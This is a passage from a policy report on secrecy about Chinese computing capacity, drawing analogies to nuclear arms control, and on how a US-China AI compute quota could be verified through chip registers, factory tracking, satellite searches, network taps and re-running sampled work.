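Wu's recent work suggests that China's secrecy stems mainly from vulnerability and partly from history. In his 2025 *International Security* article, *Keeping Pace with the Times*, he describes an arms control tradition that China developed as the weaker party. It puts military modernisation ahead of reassuring others and requires great secrecy. Chinese leaders learned from the nuclear test bans to see arms control as a way for the superpowers to hold China back. When China signed the comprehensive ban in 1996, it had carried out 45 tests and the United States had carried out 1,050.

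Wu now thinks that China should give more weight to reducing the risk of nuclear war. In an earlier article on the superpowers' negotiations, *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition*, he had already recommended that Beijing learn from their regular dialogue and openness about modernisation. But he doubts that Chinese strategists will see a shared interest in risk reduction until they believe their forces can survive a first strike, so he asks the United States to restrain its offensive and defensive programmes.

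Li Bin, a physicist at Tsinghua, expects that as Chinese missiles become harder to destroy, their safety will come to depend on hiding their locations rather than their number, Wu reports in the chapter for Li and Zhao. China could then publish the total.

China has accepted inspections of its chemical plants, which reveal nothing about where it keeps its missiles. This is good evidence that it doesn't simply dislike inspectors. By the end of 2024 it had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites. The State Council Information Office reports that no other country has received more. During the negotiations, China wanted tighter limits on inspections than the United States did. Wu writes that the two countries' positions later reversed. The US Senate added restrictions when it ratified the convention, while Chinese officials and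 companies welcomed inspectors.

China has opened some nuclear sites too. In the 1980s and 1990s American visitors saw its test sites and almost all of its facilities for developing nuclear weapons. Wu writes that the Chinese knew some of the visitors were intelligence officers. China's arsenal was small and vulnerable then, so a weak state can sometimes be open if relations are good and the visitors don't see the deployed missiles. The exchanges between the two countries' laboratories ended after a 1999 congressional report accused China of stealing American warhead designs. According to Niu, China offered to restart them if the United States would agree that they had been legal and had benefited both countries, but the United States was reluctant to do so.

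Habit also explains some of the secrecy. When Wu wrote his chapter, no map showed the headquarters of China's missile force, although two American defence secretaries had visited it. Wu blamed inertia and a closed political culture. Agencies could easily classify information and had little reason to release it.

Some of the secrecy may also keep China free to expand its arsenal. In the same chapter, Wu urged the government to publish an upper limit, such as 300 or 500 warheads, which by his reasoning would not have helped an attacker. China never published one, and its arsenal has since passed both figures. Had it done so, Beijing would have had to stop building at the limit or explain why it had exceeded it.

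A safe arsenal does not guarantee openness either. In 2021, Britain stopped publishing how many warheads and missiles it had deployed, although its submarines were no easier to find than before. The Soviet Union's record only partly fits the theory that states become more open as their arsenals become safer. It rejected Open Skies in 1955, when it was weak, and accepted inspectors in 1987, when it had tens of thousands of warheads. But it had also refused inspectors through many years of growing strength, and the policy changed only under a new leadership.

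Vulnerability therefore probably best explains which facts China guards most closely, and a more survivable force should make those facts less dangerous to reveal. So far it has not made China noticeably more open about them. Wu reports that Chinese officials still worry about whether their weapons will survive in future, because American sensors, weapons and defences are improving too. If these improve as fast as China's forces do, Beijing may continue to feel too vulnerable to publish a total.

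## Would secrecy about computing capacity protect a state in the same way?

Secrecy about compute would probably protect a trailing state less well than secrecy about missiles does, and the dangers it protects against are partly different. China hides its missiles so that no attacker can be sure of destroying them all. Hiding chips might make data centres harder to sabotage or bomb. It might also keep smuggling routes open, leave the United States unsure how far ahead it is, or win China better terms in a negotiation. The evidence on Chinese practice so far mostly concerns smuggling and ordinary business secrets, and there is little sign that fear of attack is the motive.

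### What outsiders can't see, and who is hiding it

The clearest sign of a state policy of secrecy is China's treatment of the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. According to TechSpot, Beijing stopped submitting its most capable systems when relations with the United States worsened, and Chinese institutions have been largely absent since 2023.

In June 2026 China returned to the top of the TOP500 supercomputer ranking. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) describes a previously unlisted machine in Shenzhen that ran the standard test at 2.198 exaflops (billion billion operations per second), compared with 1.809 for the best American system. The machine was still first in November, when TOP500 (2026) noted no other big system from China.

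The LineShine supercomputer reveals little about China's standing in AI. It has no AI chips, and on a test closer to AI work it came fourth, scoring less than half as much as the leading American machine. In Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026), experts said its top ranking might reflect Beijing's desire to show self-sufficiency more than its standing in AI. China had publicised a strength and kept the rest of its computing capacity secret, much as Wu thought it should publicise missile tests but not the exact number of missiles.

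Huawei's output is uncertain for more ordinary reasons. Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 chips for 2025 is four times the Trump administration's. For 2026, Epoch AI expects 1.5 million chips, with a little under 4% of the computing power that Nvidia will ship, or 6% at most. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) cited a lower estimate to senators, 1% to 2% of American output. Some of the confusion arises because sources count different things. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* gave a figure of up to a million dies (single pieces of silicon) for 2025, but each Ascend 910C chip contains two dies.

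Most chip companies, including American ones, don't disclose exact sales, as Epoch AI found when it compiled its sales data. Huawei is fairly open about its plans. In September 2026 it brought forward its chip schedule and admitted that it couldn't meet demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

But Huawei also has to consider sanctions. A teardown of the 910C found silicon from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. By Epoch AI's estimates, about 510,000 of the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will depend on memory it stockpiled or smuggled. If Huawei published how many chips of each model it made, American officials could work out roughly how much foreign memory it was getting.

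Chip smugglers need secrecy to avoid American prosecutors. Juniewicz notes that selling the banned chips is legal inside China, so smugglers most need to hide the part of the route outside it. In the largest case, prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Super Micro diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers. If all of them reached China, the scheme supplied the equivalent of 141,000 H100s, about a fifth of the median estimate for all smuggling. Secrecy matters a great deal to such a scheme because a single arrest can close the route and expose years of earlier shipments.

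The least certain figure is the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that they rent anywhere from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents from American cloud companies. Most of the secrecy is on the American side, because the cloud companies don't publish the figure and apparently don't give it to the US government, which could learn a good deal by asking them.

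Governments may also know more than public estimates suggest. ChinaTalk's analysts hoped the United States had a credible secret count. Their own count of chips, 2.7 million H100-equivalents, was close to their estimate based on usage, but they admitted both could be wrong.

If a treaty let China declare its smuggled chips without penalty and buy more openly, China would have much less reason to hide its computing capacity, though fear of attack would be harder to remove.

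### Deterrence by sabotage

That fear would grow if governments adopted the strategy that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that a state close to building AI far beyond human ability would threaten its rivals' survival, whether it kept control of the AI or lost it. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project, and a state that expected this would not try to build such AI.

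The rivals would start with espionage. They might then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often, and after that openly hack a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes would come near the end, followed by wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think the major powers are already in this situation, because data centres are so hard to protect. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building it above ground and push the project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees.

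Hiding missiles can make nuclear deterrence more stable because it relies on weapons that the enemy can't destroy. Hiding a data centre makes MAIM less stable, since states must be able to destroy each other's AI projects for it to work. A government can't deter a project it doesn't know about, and if it suspects one, it may attack every large site it can find. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only serve customers. They also want formal understandings that nobody will fortify data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences.

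A state that expects its data centres to be targets would treat their size and location as military secrets. A trailing state would like to see its rival's data centres and conceal its own. It probably has fewer large ones, so losing any one of them would do more damage. A compute treaty would need a complete declaration of sites and chips, which would also give a rival a list of targets.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether MAIM would stay stable. If large projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, rivals could threaten only a missile attack, which is a much more dangerous threat to make. Hendrycks and colleagues consider such attacks a last resort and probably unnecessary, but they would be unnecessary only if cyberattacks continued to work.

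### Why a hidden chip is not a hidden missile

A state can't retaliate with a data centre as it can with a missile. A single surviving missile could still destroy a city. But if an attack destroyed 90% of a trailing state's chips, the rest would be no threat to the attacker, and a compute ratio of 10:1 would become 100:1, so an attacker that only wants to stay ahead doesn't need to find every chip.

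Hiding one site therefore protects only that site. Koopmanschap and Barten thought a state might conceal as many as 100,000 H100-equivalents in one place, which is about a twentieth of what China had at the end of 2025 on Juniewicz's median estimate. China deters American missile strikes on its data centres mainly with its own missiles, and perhaps with its ability to sabotage American data centres in return.

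Large data centres are also hard to hide. They show up in satellite photographs and on the power grid, and the largest American ones now draw about a gigawatt, according to Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that even a secretive government project in the American desert would be "easily observed by satellite".

A state could scatter its chips among smaller buildings, but this makes them less useful for training. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* listed fragmentation among developers and high defect rates as reasons Chinese chips were hard to use for the largest training runs.

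LineShine gives some idea of how large a computing system can stay out of public view. TechSpot describes it as unannounced before its debut, and it draws 42 megawatts, enough to run very roughly 30,000 H100s with their cooling. American intelligence may have known about it before then.

Hidden chips also take much longer to use than hidden missiles, which a crew can launch in hours at most. If a training run takes a million chips 30 days, it would take 100,000 hidden chips 300 days. At the growth rate McGuire gives, the largest runs elsewhere would more than triple in size in that time. Chips stored in a warehouse would first need a building, power and cooling.

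An important exception is a state that already has a capable model, perhaps a stolen one. It could run that model on hidden chips almost as soon as it switched them on. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a human. If AI systems came to do most AI research, a reserve of chips that could run many copies might change the race within weeks.

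### What doubt could still achieve

The best argument for the analogy is that doubt about China's compute could discourage the United States from trying to gain a decisive lead. Suppose American leaders believe they have ten times China's compute and that a year of all-out effort would give them a lead China could not close. If China might have three times the compute they have counted, the same effort could end in a close and dangerous race, so they might prefer a negotiated limit. China could create this doubt without hiding any large data centre, because smuggled and rented chips can make its total compute uncertain even if satellites monitor the biggest sites.

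*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) lends some support to the idea that secrecy about computing capacity could protect a state. In its model, governments either pause completely or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. A front-runner confident of winning may choose to race, whereas uncertainty can leave neither side sure of victory. But the model's uncertainty is about whether superintelligence is possible, which is quite different from uncertainty about a rival's chips.

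Doubt might also make the leader go faster, as it did during the missile gap, or prevent both sides from stopping. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models companies that would each stop developing a dangerous technology if their rivals stopped. When they can't monitor each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for the others to quit. Governments that wanted a mutual halt could face the same problem.

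Compute is also only a rough guide to who is ahead. Chan points out that many Chinese companies publish their models along with detailed technical reports. In April 2026 he estimated that the best of them were several months or more behind the leading American ones. Americans can test those models, which they can't do with Chinese missiles, even without knowing how many chips China has. Hiding compute therefore creates much less doubt unless China also withholds its best models.

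### Does knowing a rival's position make a race safer?

Formal models of technology races give mixed results on this question. In the simplest model, from *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c − s* always wins, so safety slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

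A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is enmity. When *e* = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

If every team can see every other team's capability, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the next team and *e* is the enmity between teams. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader that is 0.2 ahead accepts an 80% chance of disaster. If it were more careful, the second team could benefit from cutting its own safety to overtake it. A leader that is far enough ahead can be completely safe without making it worthwhile for the second team to do this.

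When teams know only their own capability, strong ones are careful because they expect to win anyway, and weak ones gamble. A disaster then becomes likely only if all the teams are weak. For two teams, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (μ) | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
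|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Knowing the rival's capability usually makes things worse, but it helps when enmity is low and cutting corners matters a lot compared with skill.

This model assumes that the team with the highest score is certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, drop that assumption. In their model of two states, the chance that state 1 wins is

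1 / (1 + exp[−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)])

where *k* is capability minus safety and *m* is how decisive a small lead is. Suppose the two states are level and one of them gives up a tenth of full safety. If *m* is 1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 52%. If *m* is 6, it rises to 65%, which is much more tempting.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness about capabilities is riskier than secrecy only when small leads are very decisive. In the case they plot, openness becomes riskier at *m* = 6. Below that, it is safer, because states that discover a wide gap compete less, and states that discover a narrow gap gain little by cutting corners.

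The paper gives historical examples of both effects. Eisenhower let the American satellite programme proceed slowly until Sputnik showed how close the race was. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race with its rivals. The missile gap is an example of the opposite effect. These examples show that the model can describe real events, but they don't test it.

Applying either model to compute quotas takes some caution, because the competitors in the models draw their capabilities from the same range and can't change them, whereas the United States starts far ahead and both countries are buying chips. Neither model includes sabotage or treaties. If their logic still holds, a publicly known lead of 10:1 should leave the United States more room to be careful than a known lead of 2.5:1. Chinese secrecy would then reduce the risk if China were closer than Americans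 think, and increase it if China were further behind than they think.

A wide gap may not make the trailing state more cautious, though. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a trailing state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, holds off using a risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the same work as finding that a wider gap makes the race more dangerous when the rivals are bitter enemies.

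Armstrong and colleagues add in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and therefore to reach agreements. They leave this effect out of their calculations, but it may matter more for a quota than anything they include.

### Secrecy as a bargaining tool

Earlier work on arms races, reviewed by Emery-Xu and colleagues, suggests that secrecy can also help a state bargain for better terms. Andrew Kydd found that states with a reputation for weakness tend to arm secretly before they bargain. Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori found that states prefer to keep their strength secret even when this makes war more likely.

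China may already have benefited from American uncertainty. McGuire says the Trump administration approved H200 sales partly because it worried that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor to Nvidia, a worry he thinks was mistaken. If he is right, an overestimate of Chinese production helped loosen American export controls, although Huawei's publicity may have contributed to that overestimate as much as its secrecy did.

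Beijing then made little use of the opportunity. It told Chinese technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their overseas operations, while American rules required them to use H200s only inside China. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reported that no H200s had shipped as a result. McGuire had called China's earlier refusal of the weaker H20 almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. Feith offered other possible reasons for the resistance to H200s, including that Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy from Huawei and that better chips were available through smuggling and rental. An American negotiator who can't see China's stock has trouble telling whether China is bluffing or doesn't need the chips.

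In talks about quotas, the same uncertainty could work against China. Suppose China has 2 million chips, the United States has 20 million, and American officials think China might have 3 million. If the two governments base their quotas on existing stocks, China can ask for a ratio of 6.7:1 instead of 10:1. But if China accepts a quota of 2 million, American officials will worry that it still has another million. In the simple model earlier in this report, that doubt raises the lowest ratio the United States will accept from 2:1 to 3:1, and China can lower it again only by proving that the extra chips don't exist.

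## How could a compute quota be checked, and what might escape?

Neither China nor the United States could prove directly that it has no extra chips. Inspectors would have to count the chips each state declared, track new ones from the factory and search for undeclared sites. If the treaty also limited what the chips may do, inspectors would have to check how they were used. Evidence on how well this would work comes from technical studies and a few pilot projects. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that they focused mostly on controlling chips that inspectors already know about, and less on new or hidden ones.

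### Counting what each side declares

Each government would first list its data centres, the AI chips in them and the owners. A central register would then record every sale or move. Inspectors would visit, count the chips and check a random sample of identification numbers against the list. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated that states could have both the register and the counts working in under a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspections as usable now, but says they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Cameras and jointly watched gates could cover the time between visits.

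The amount of inspection work depends on how small a site the treaty covers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. Inspectors could visit all of those. But 10,000 to 30,000 data centres draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and most of them probably have few AI chips or none. One of the eight proposals would monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s.

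Inspectors would also have to look into missing chips. A state could report a chip as scrapped, buy a replacement under its quota and go on using the old one elsewhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore suggests following random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction.

A less intrusive way to locate a chip is to send it a message from a trusted server and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow down the area. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classifies this method as non-invasive, and the method need only reveal a chip's general location. But the chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could reply from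 somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could protect their keys from a determined government.

Chips that the two countries bought before the agreement are the hardest to count. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. Those chips could be anywhere, and a million is almost as many as the same data attributes to China. An error of that size could nearly double a Chinese quota but would hardly affect an American one. Manufacturers' sales records would probably reduce the uncertainty.

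### Following new chips from the factory

New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used for the most advanced chips. Scher and Thiergart counted fewer than 20 factories producing cutting-edge AI chips. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to a declared data centre.

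Koopmanschap and Barten consider this technically sufficient today. If inspectors couldn't track a factory's output, the parties could halt production there. Koopmanschap and Barten also think that building a secret factory that could make frontier AI chips is infeasible and will probably remain so for some years.

The analysis covers only technical feasibility, not how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Most of the companies involved are in neither country, so the two governments would need help from Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. They would also need inspectors in the Chinese factories that supply Huawei, because outsiders' estimates of its output vary widely. Six of the eight proposals would track chip production, but only three include factory inspections.

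If factory tracking works, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement begins. After that, a hidden stock could not grow, and it would lose value as its chips aged.

### Searching for undeclared sites

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs cooling towers or chillers that are unusual for a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, in which an image-classification program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. Electricity records can't single out very small AI sites either, because millions of ordinary commercial customers use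 as much power.

Scher and Thiergart are more pessimistic. They think searches may find secret data centres with more than 50,000 chips, but they would rather rely on tracking the chips. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods.

These estimates differ partly because they make different assumptions about how hard a state tries to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10,000 H100s is for a site that nobody is trying to hide. They too think a state might conceal a site up to ten times larger if it tried. The 10,000 figure also comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

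Satellites would miss small clusters, but hiding a tenth of the chips that China had legally acquired by the end of 2025 would take 120 sites of 1,000 H100-equivalents each. Every site would need builders, technicians and a power supply, so many people would know about it.

That is why three of Baker and colleagues' six layers of verification depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. The other three use features inside the chips, devices that record network traffic, and sensors such as power meters. Baker and colleagues count 287 people credited with contributing to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 credited on Google's Gemini. States could start using the three methods that depend on people quickly, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that carefully chose and watched its staff. They will also become less useful as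 AI systems take over more of the work.

### Checking what declared chips are doing

If a treaty limits only the number of chips each state holds, inspectors just need to count them. They also need to know what the chips are doing if the treaty limits how much compute a state may use, or allows extra chips only for serving customers. For example, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a proposal called Plan A, in which the United States and China would declare their compute, let inspectors count chips, and train models only in audited clusters.

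Checking how compute is used could expose AI companies' models and code, their most valuable secrets. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to prove compliance while revealing as little else as possible.

One of the simplest methods is to limit the connections between chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange enormous amounts of data, but answering text questions requires much less communication. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything outside. The groups could still serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would check the networking equipment without seeing any code. However, the limits could interfere with permitted uses such as video, and new training methods might need less communication.

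Power meters are also fairly discreet. They can help show whether a data centre is doing more work than it declared, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that a meter alone can't confirm that the declared work took place.

Network taps, which are devices that copy the data passing through a cable, provide more detailed evidence. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), taps record all the traffic in and out of a data centre as hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and any change to the data almost certainly changes the code. The operator must later show, when asked, that its declared work matches the recorded traffic.

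Someone still has to compare the declared work with the record, and that requires access to the operator's data. Baker and colleagues propose doing this in a "trusted cluster", a small data centre that both sides help to secure. The inspecting side supplies and runs the computers so that it can trust the results, while the inspected side controls what leaves the building and can limit the output to a verdict. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) describes a similar scheme that combines special-purpose devices in data centres with a mutually verified data centre for the analysis.

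### Re-running a sample of the work

As an invented example, suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for a 30-day month, or 7.2 million chip-hours. The operator divides its record of the month's work into 72,000 segments of 100 chip-hours each. It gives the inspectors a hash of every segment, so it can't change the record later without their noticing.

The inspectors now choose 300 segments at random. The operator sends the code and data for those segments to the trusted cluster, which repeats the work and compares the results. This takes 30,000 chip-hours, or 0.4% of the original work, so about 42 chips could do it in a month.

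If the operator falsified a fraction *f* of the segments, and re-running always exposes a false one, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)³⁰⁰

| Share of segments falsified | Equivalent number of chips misused all month | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 26% |
| 1% | 100 | 95% |
| 2% | 200 | 99.8% |

The chance of detection depends on the share of false segments and hardly at all on the size of the data centre. Inspectors could check a site ten times larger with the same 300 segments, although 1% of its work would then equal the work of 1,000 chips.

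Re-running can miss a false segment. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware, so inspectors have to accept approximate matches. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might be able to invent a plausible record of work it never did, and that tests to detect this need more research. If each re-run had only a 50% chance of exposing a false segment, the chance of catching an operator that falsified 1% of its segments would drop from 95% to 78%.

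The sample also covers only the work that the operator declared. To find out whether the chips did anything else, inspectors need taps or meters to check whether the declared work accounts for nearly all of the 7.2 million chip-hours. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes combining taps and sampling in this way and analysing the data on computers with no outside connection.

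### Attestation and mathematical proof

Security features inside the chips could provide more precise evidence. With secure boot, a chip runs only approved system software. That software could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a result, a technique known as hardware attestation. A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on data they keep hidden from each other. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

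Baker and colleagues think attestation could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but they don't expect current or next-generation chips to be secure enough. Chipmakers have a mixed record on security features. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. If the flaw is in the hardware, replacing the chips may be the only remedy, and they calculate that four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. American inspectors would also have to trust Huawei's chips, and Chinese inspectors would have to trust Nvidia's.

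Engineers could avoid redesigning the AI chip by putting a secure processor beside it and enclosing both in a case that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. They could also do this with existing chips. Both governments would have to be sure that nobody had built a secret weakness into the processor or the case.

Zero-knowledge proofs need no trusted chip. As *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) explains, they let one party confirm a claim about hidden data without learning anything else. For example, an operator could prove that a certain answer came from an approved model without revealing the model.

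Existing methods for producing cryptographic proofs can take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), according to Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. At 200 seconds each, proofs for a million queries a day would keep about 2,300 machines busy around the clock. Anchuri and colleagues propose a method that needs less computation, in which the operator commits to a record of the whole calculation and reveals only a few randomly chosen steps. This gives statistical evidence instead of a full proof.

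### How soon could states use these methods?

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long several of these methods would take to prepare. The methods available soonest generally require the most physical access.

| Method | Access it requires | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and owners | Companies' records | Under 1 year |
| Counting chips | Inside data centres | Under 1 year |
| Jointly watched gates | Entrances to data centres | Under 2 years |
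| Locating chips by timed replies | An internet connection | 2–4 years |
| Secure processor beside each chip | Temporary access to the chips | 1–2 years to develop, about 1 more to produce and install |

These estimates date from November 2024, but the slower methods have made less than two years' progress towards use in the two years since, because few people have been working on them. Baker and colleagues found in early 2025 that most of the specific problems they listed were receiving little or no work. The largest grants they mention for research on chip-based mechanisms came to $4.1 million in 2024, and they expected another $2–10 million in 2025.

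The pilots so far are small. The engineering firm Amodo is using a single rack of Nvidia H200s to build a system that combines network taps with re-running. Amodo also describes a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods on racks of H100 servers and publishes the results, including the failures. The failures will be more informative than the successes, because a treaty would have to withstand a government's best attempt to cheat.

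Harack and colleagues conclude that states could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, even on pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. Baker and colleagues say only that states "could eventually" do so, and expect that methods relying on chips and sensors could be circumvented until research makes substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart think many agreements could be verified even at short notice, because inspectors with enough access can often do without the new technology. This helps a quota on holdings most, since inspectors can count chips without any of the more advanced methods. But governments would have to let foreigners into their data centres, and the devices meant to limit what those visits reveal are mostly unfinished.

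Both governments would also have to trust the devices. Baker and colleagues warn that a tap or sensor could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage, and suggest that the two sides agree on simple, open designs and take apart random samples. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include American, British and Chinese researchers, discusses how research on verification methods could earn both countries' trust. It distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification and treats the three as complementary. It also says that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies. The paper shows that Chinese and American researchers can agree on what to study, but it does not commit either government to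 admitting inspectors.

Joint work of this kind takes time. For example, the two sides of the INF Treaty were still discussing its X-ray scanner after the treaty took effect.

### Compute abroad

Counting only the chips located in the United States and China would miss the compute that either country uses elsewhere, such as the chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, would fall under neither quota. The treaty could instead count chips by user, but inspectors would then need the cloud companies' customer records and might also need to check how the chips were used.

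Existing proposals mostly neglect this problem. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, two would require cloud companies to identify their customers, and one would restrict access for countries outside the agreement. Baker and colleagues suggest using export controls and energy policy to keep AI chips in cooperative countries, which would also mean that fewer governments have to admit inspectors.

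### Better algorithms

Even a perfect count of chips doesn't show how much a state can do with them. Developers keep finding algorithms that achieve the same result with less compute. If a new algorithm halved the compute a state needed, the state could do twice as much with its permitted chips, and inspectors would find no violation.

If both states had the same algorithms, the ratio of their effective compute would match the ratio of their quotas. But one of them might keep an improvement secret. Suppose the quotas were 4:1 and the trailing state needed only half as much compute as its rival to get the same results. The effective ratio would then be 2:1. If the leading state had the improvement instead, it would be 8:1. A government that had accepted 4:1 might therefore want to know about its rival's research as well as its hardware, and algorithms are much harder to inspect than chips.

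Algorithmic progress that both states share causes a different problem, because it makes a small hidden cluster more capable. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given model every year, then after three years 10,000 hidden chips could do what 80,000 could have done when the treaty began. Baker and colleagues doubt that any limit could prevent a specific AI capability indefinitely. They think verification is more useful for overseeing the most advanced models while governments prepare defences against what those models can do. States could also gain time by restricting chip production and perhaps the largest experiments with new algorithms, but this would be costly.

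The parties could instead reduce their quotas as algorithms improved. At the same rate of progress, they would have to halve the quotas every year to keep capabilities level, so a quota of one million chips would fall to 125,000 after three years. A hidden site of 10,000 chips would then equal 8% of the quota, up from 1%, and would be no easier to find.

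## What would inspections reveal, and which side would lose more?

Which country would lose more depends on what inspectors check. Counting chips would probably hurt China more, because it would show how few chips the country has and where it got them. The United States would probably lose more if inspectors checked what the chips were doing, because its companies have the models most worth stealing. Neither country has let the other inspect its AI data centres, so these judgements rely on public estimates of compute, disputes over export controls and reasoning about what each side has to hide.

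According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, how much a state loses from an inspection depends mainly on how sensitive the information is, how much inspectors learn beyond what they need, and how much the rival already knows from its own monitoring. If American satellites have already found a data centre, China loses little by declaring its address.

### What each kind of access gives away

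The last column of this table is a judgement, since nobody has measured these losses.

| What inspectors learn | What a rival could do with it | Who probably loses more |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of chips | Judge how badly the state needs imports, and tighten export controls when it would hurt most | Trailing state |
| Types and origins of chips | Prosecute smugglers, sanction suppliers and pick the next component to restrict | Trailing state, by a wide margin |
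| Locations of sites | Choose targets for hacking, sabotage or missiles | Trailing state, by a small margin |
| Networking between chips | Work out the largest training run the state could manage, or copy the design | Unclear |
| Utilisation (how busy the chips are) | Tell how reliable the chips are, and when a company starts and stops its experiments | Unclear |
| Workloads | Copy training methods or steal models | Leading state, by a wide margin |
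| Staff and software | Learn research plans, recruit informants and find security flaws | Leading state for research, trailing state for political security |

Revealing how chips are networked could hurt either side. Daley points out that a monitor who knew how a state's chips were connected could tell how quickly it could mobilise its compute and where the bottlenecks were. Suppose a Chinese site had 300,000 chips, but its network let only 20,000 of them train a model together. American inspectors would learn that the site was much less useful for training than its chip count implied, and that networking equipment was worth restricting. Chinese inspectors at an American site might see a network design worth copying.

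Daley also expects utilisation data to be revealing. Patterns of outages would show how reliable a country's computing base is, and a series of usage reports would show how often a company runs experiments. Disclosing outages would be awkward for a country with unreliable chips, and disclosing usage would be awkward for a country that is ahead in research.

### What China could lose from a count

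A full count would show the United States how well its export controls are working. McGuire uses an estimated Chinese chip shortage to argue for keeping the controls, and expects the shortage to worsen. ChinaTalk argued that Washington needs better information on Chinese compute to enforce its rules and see how companies evade them. A treaty inspection could provide some of that information, checked and signed by the Chinese government.

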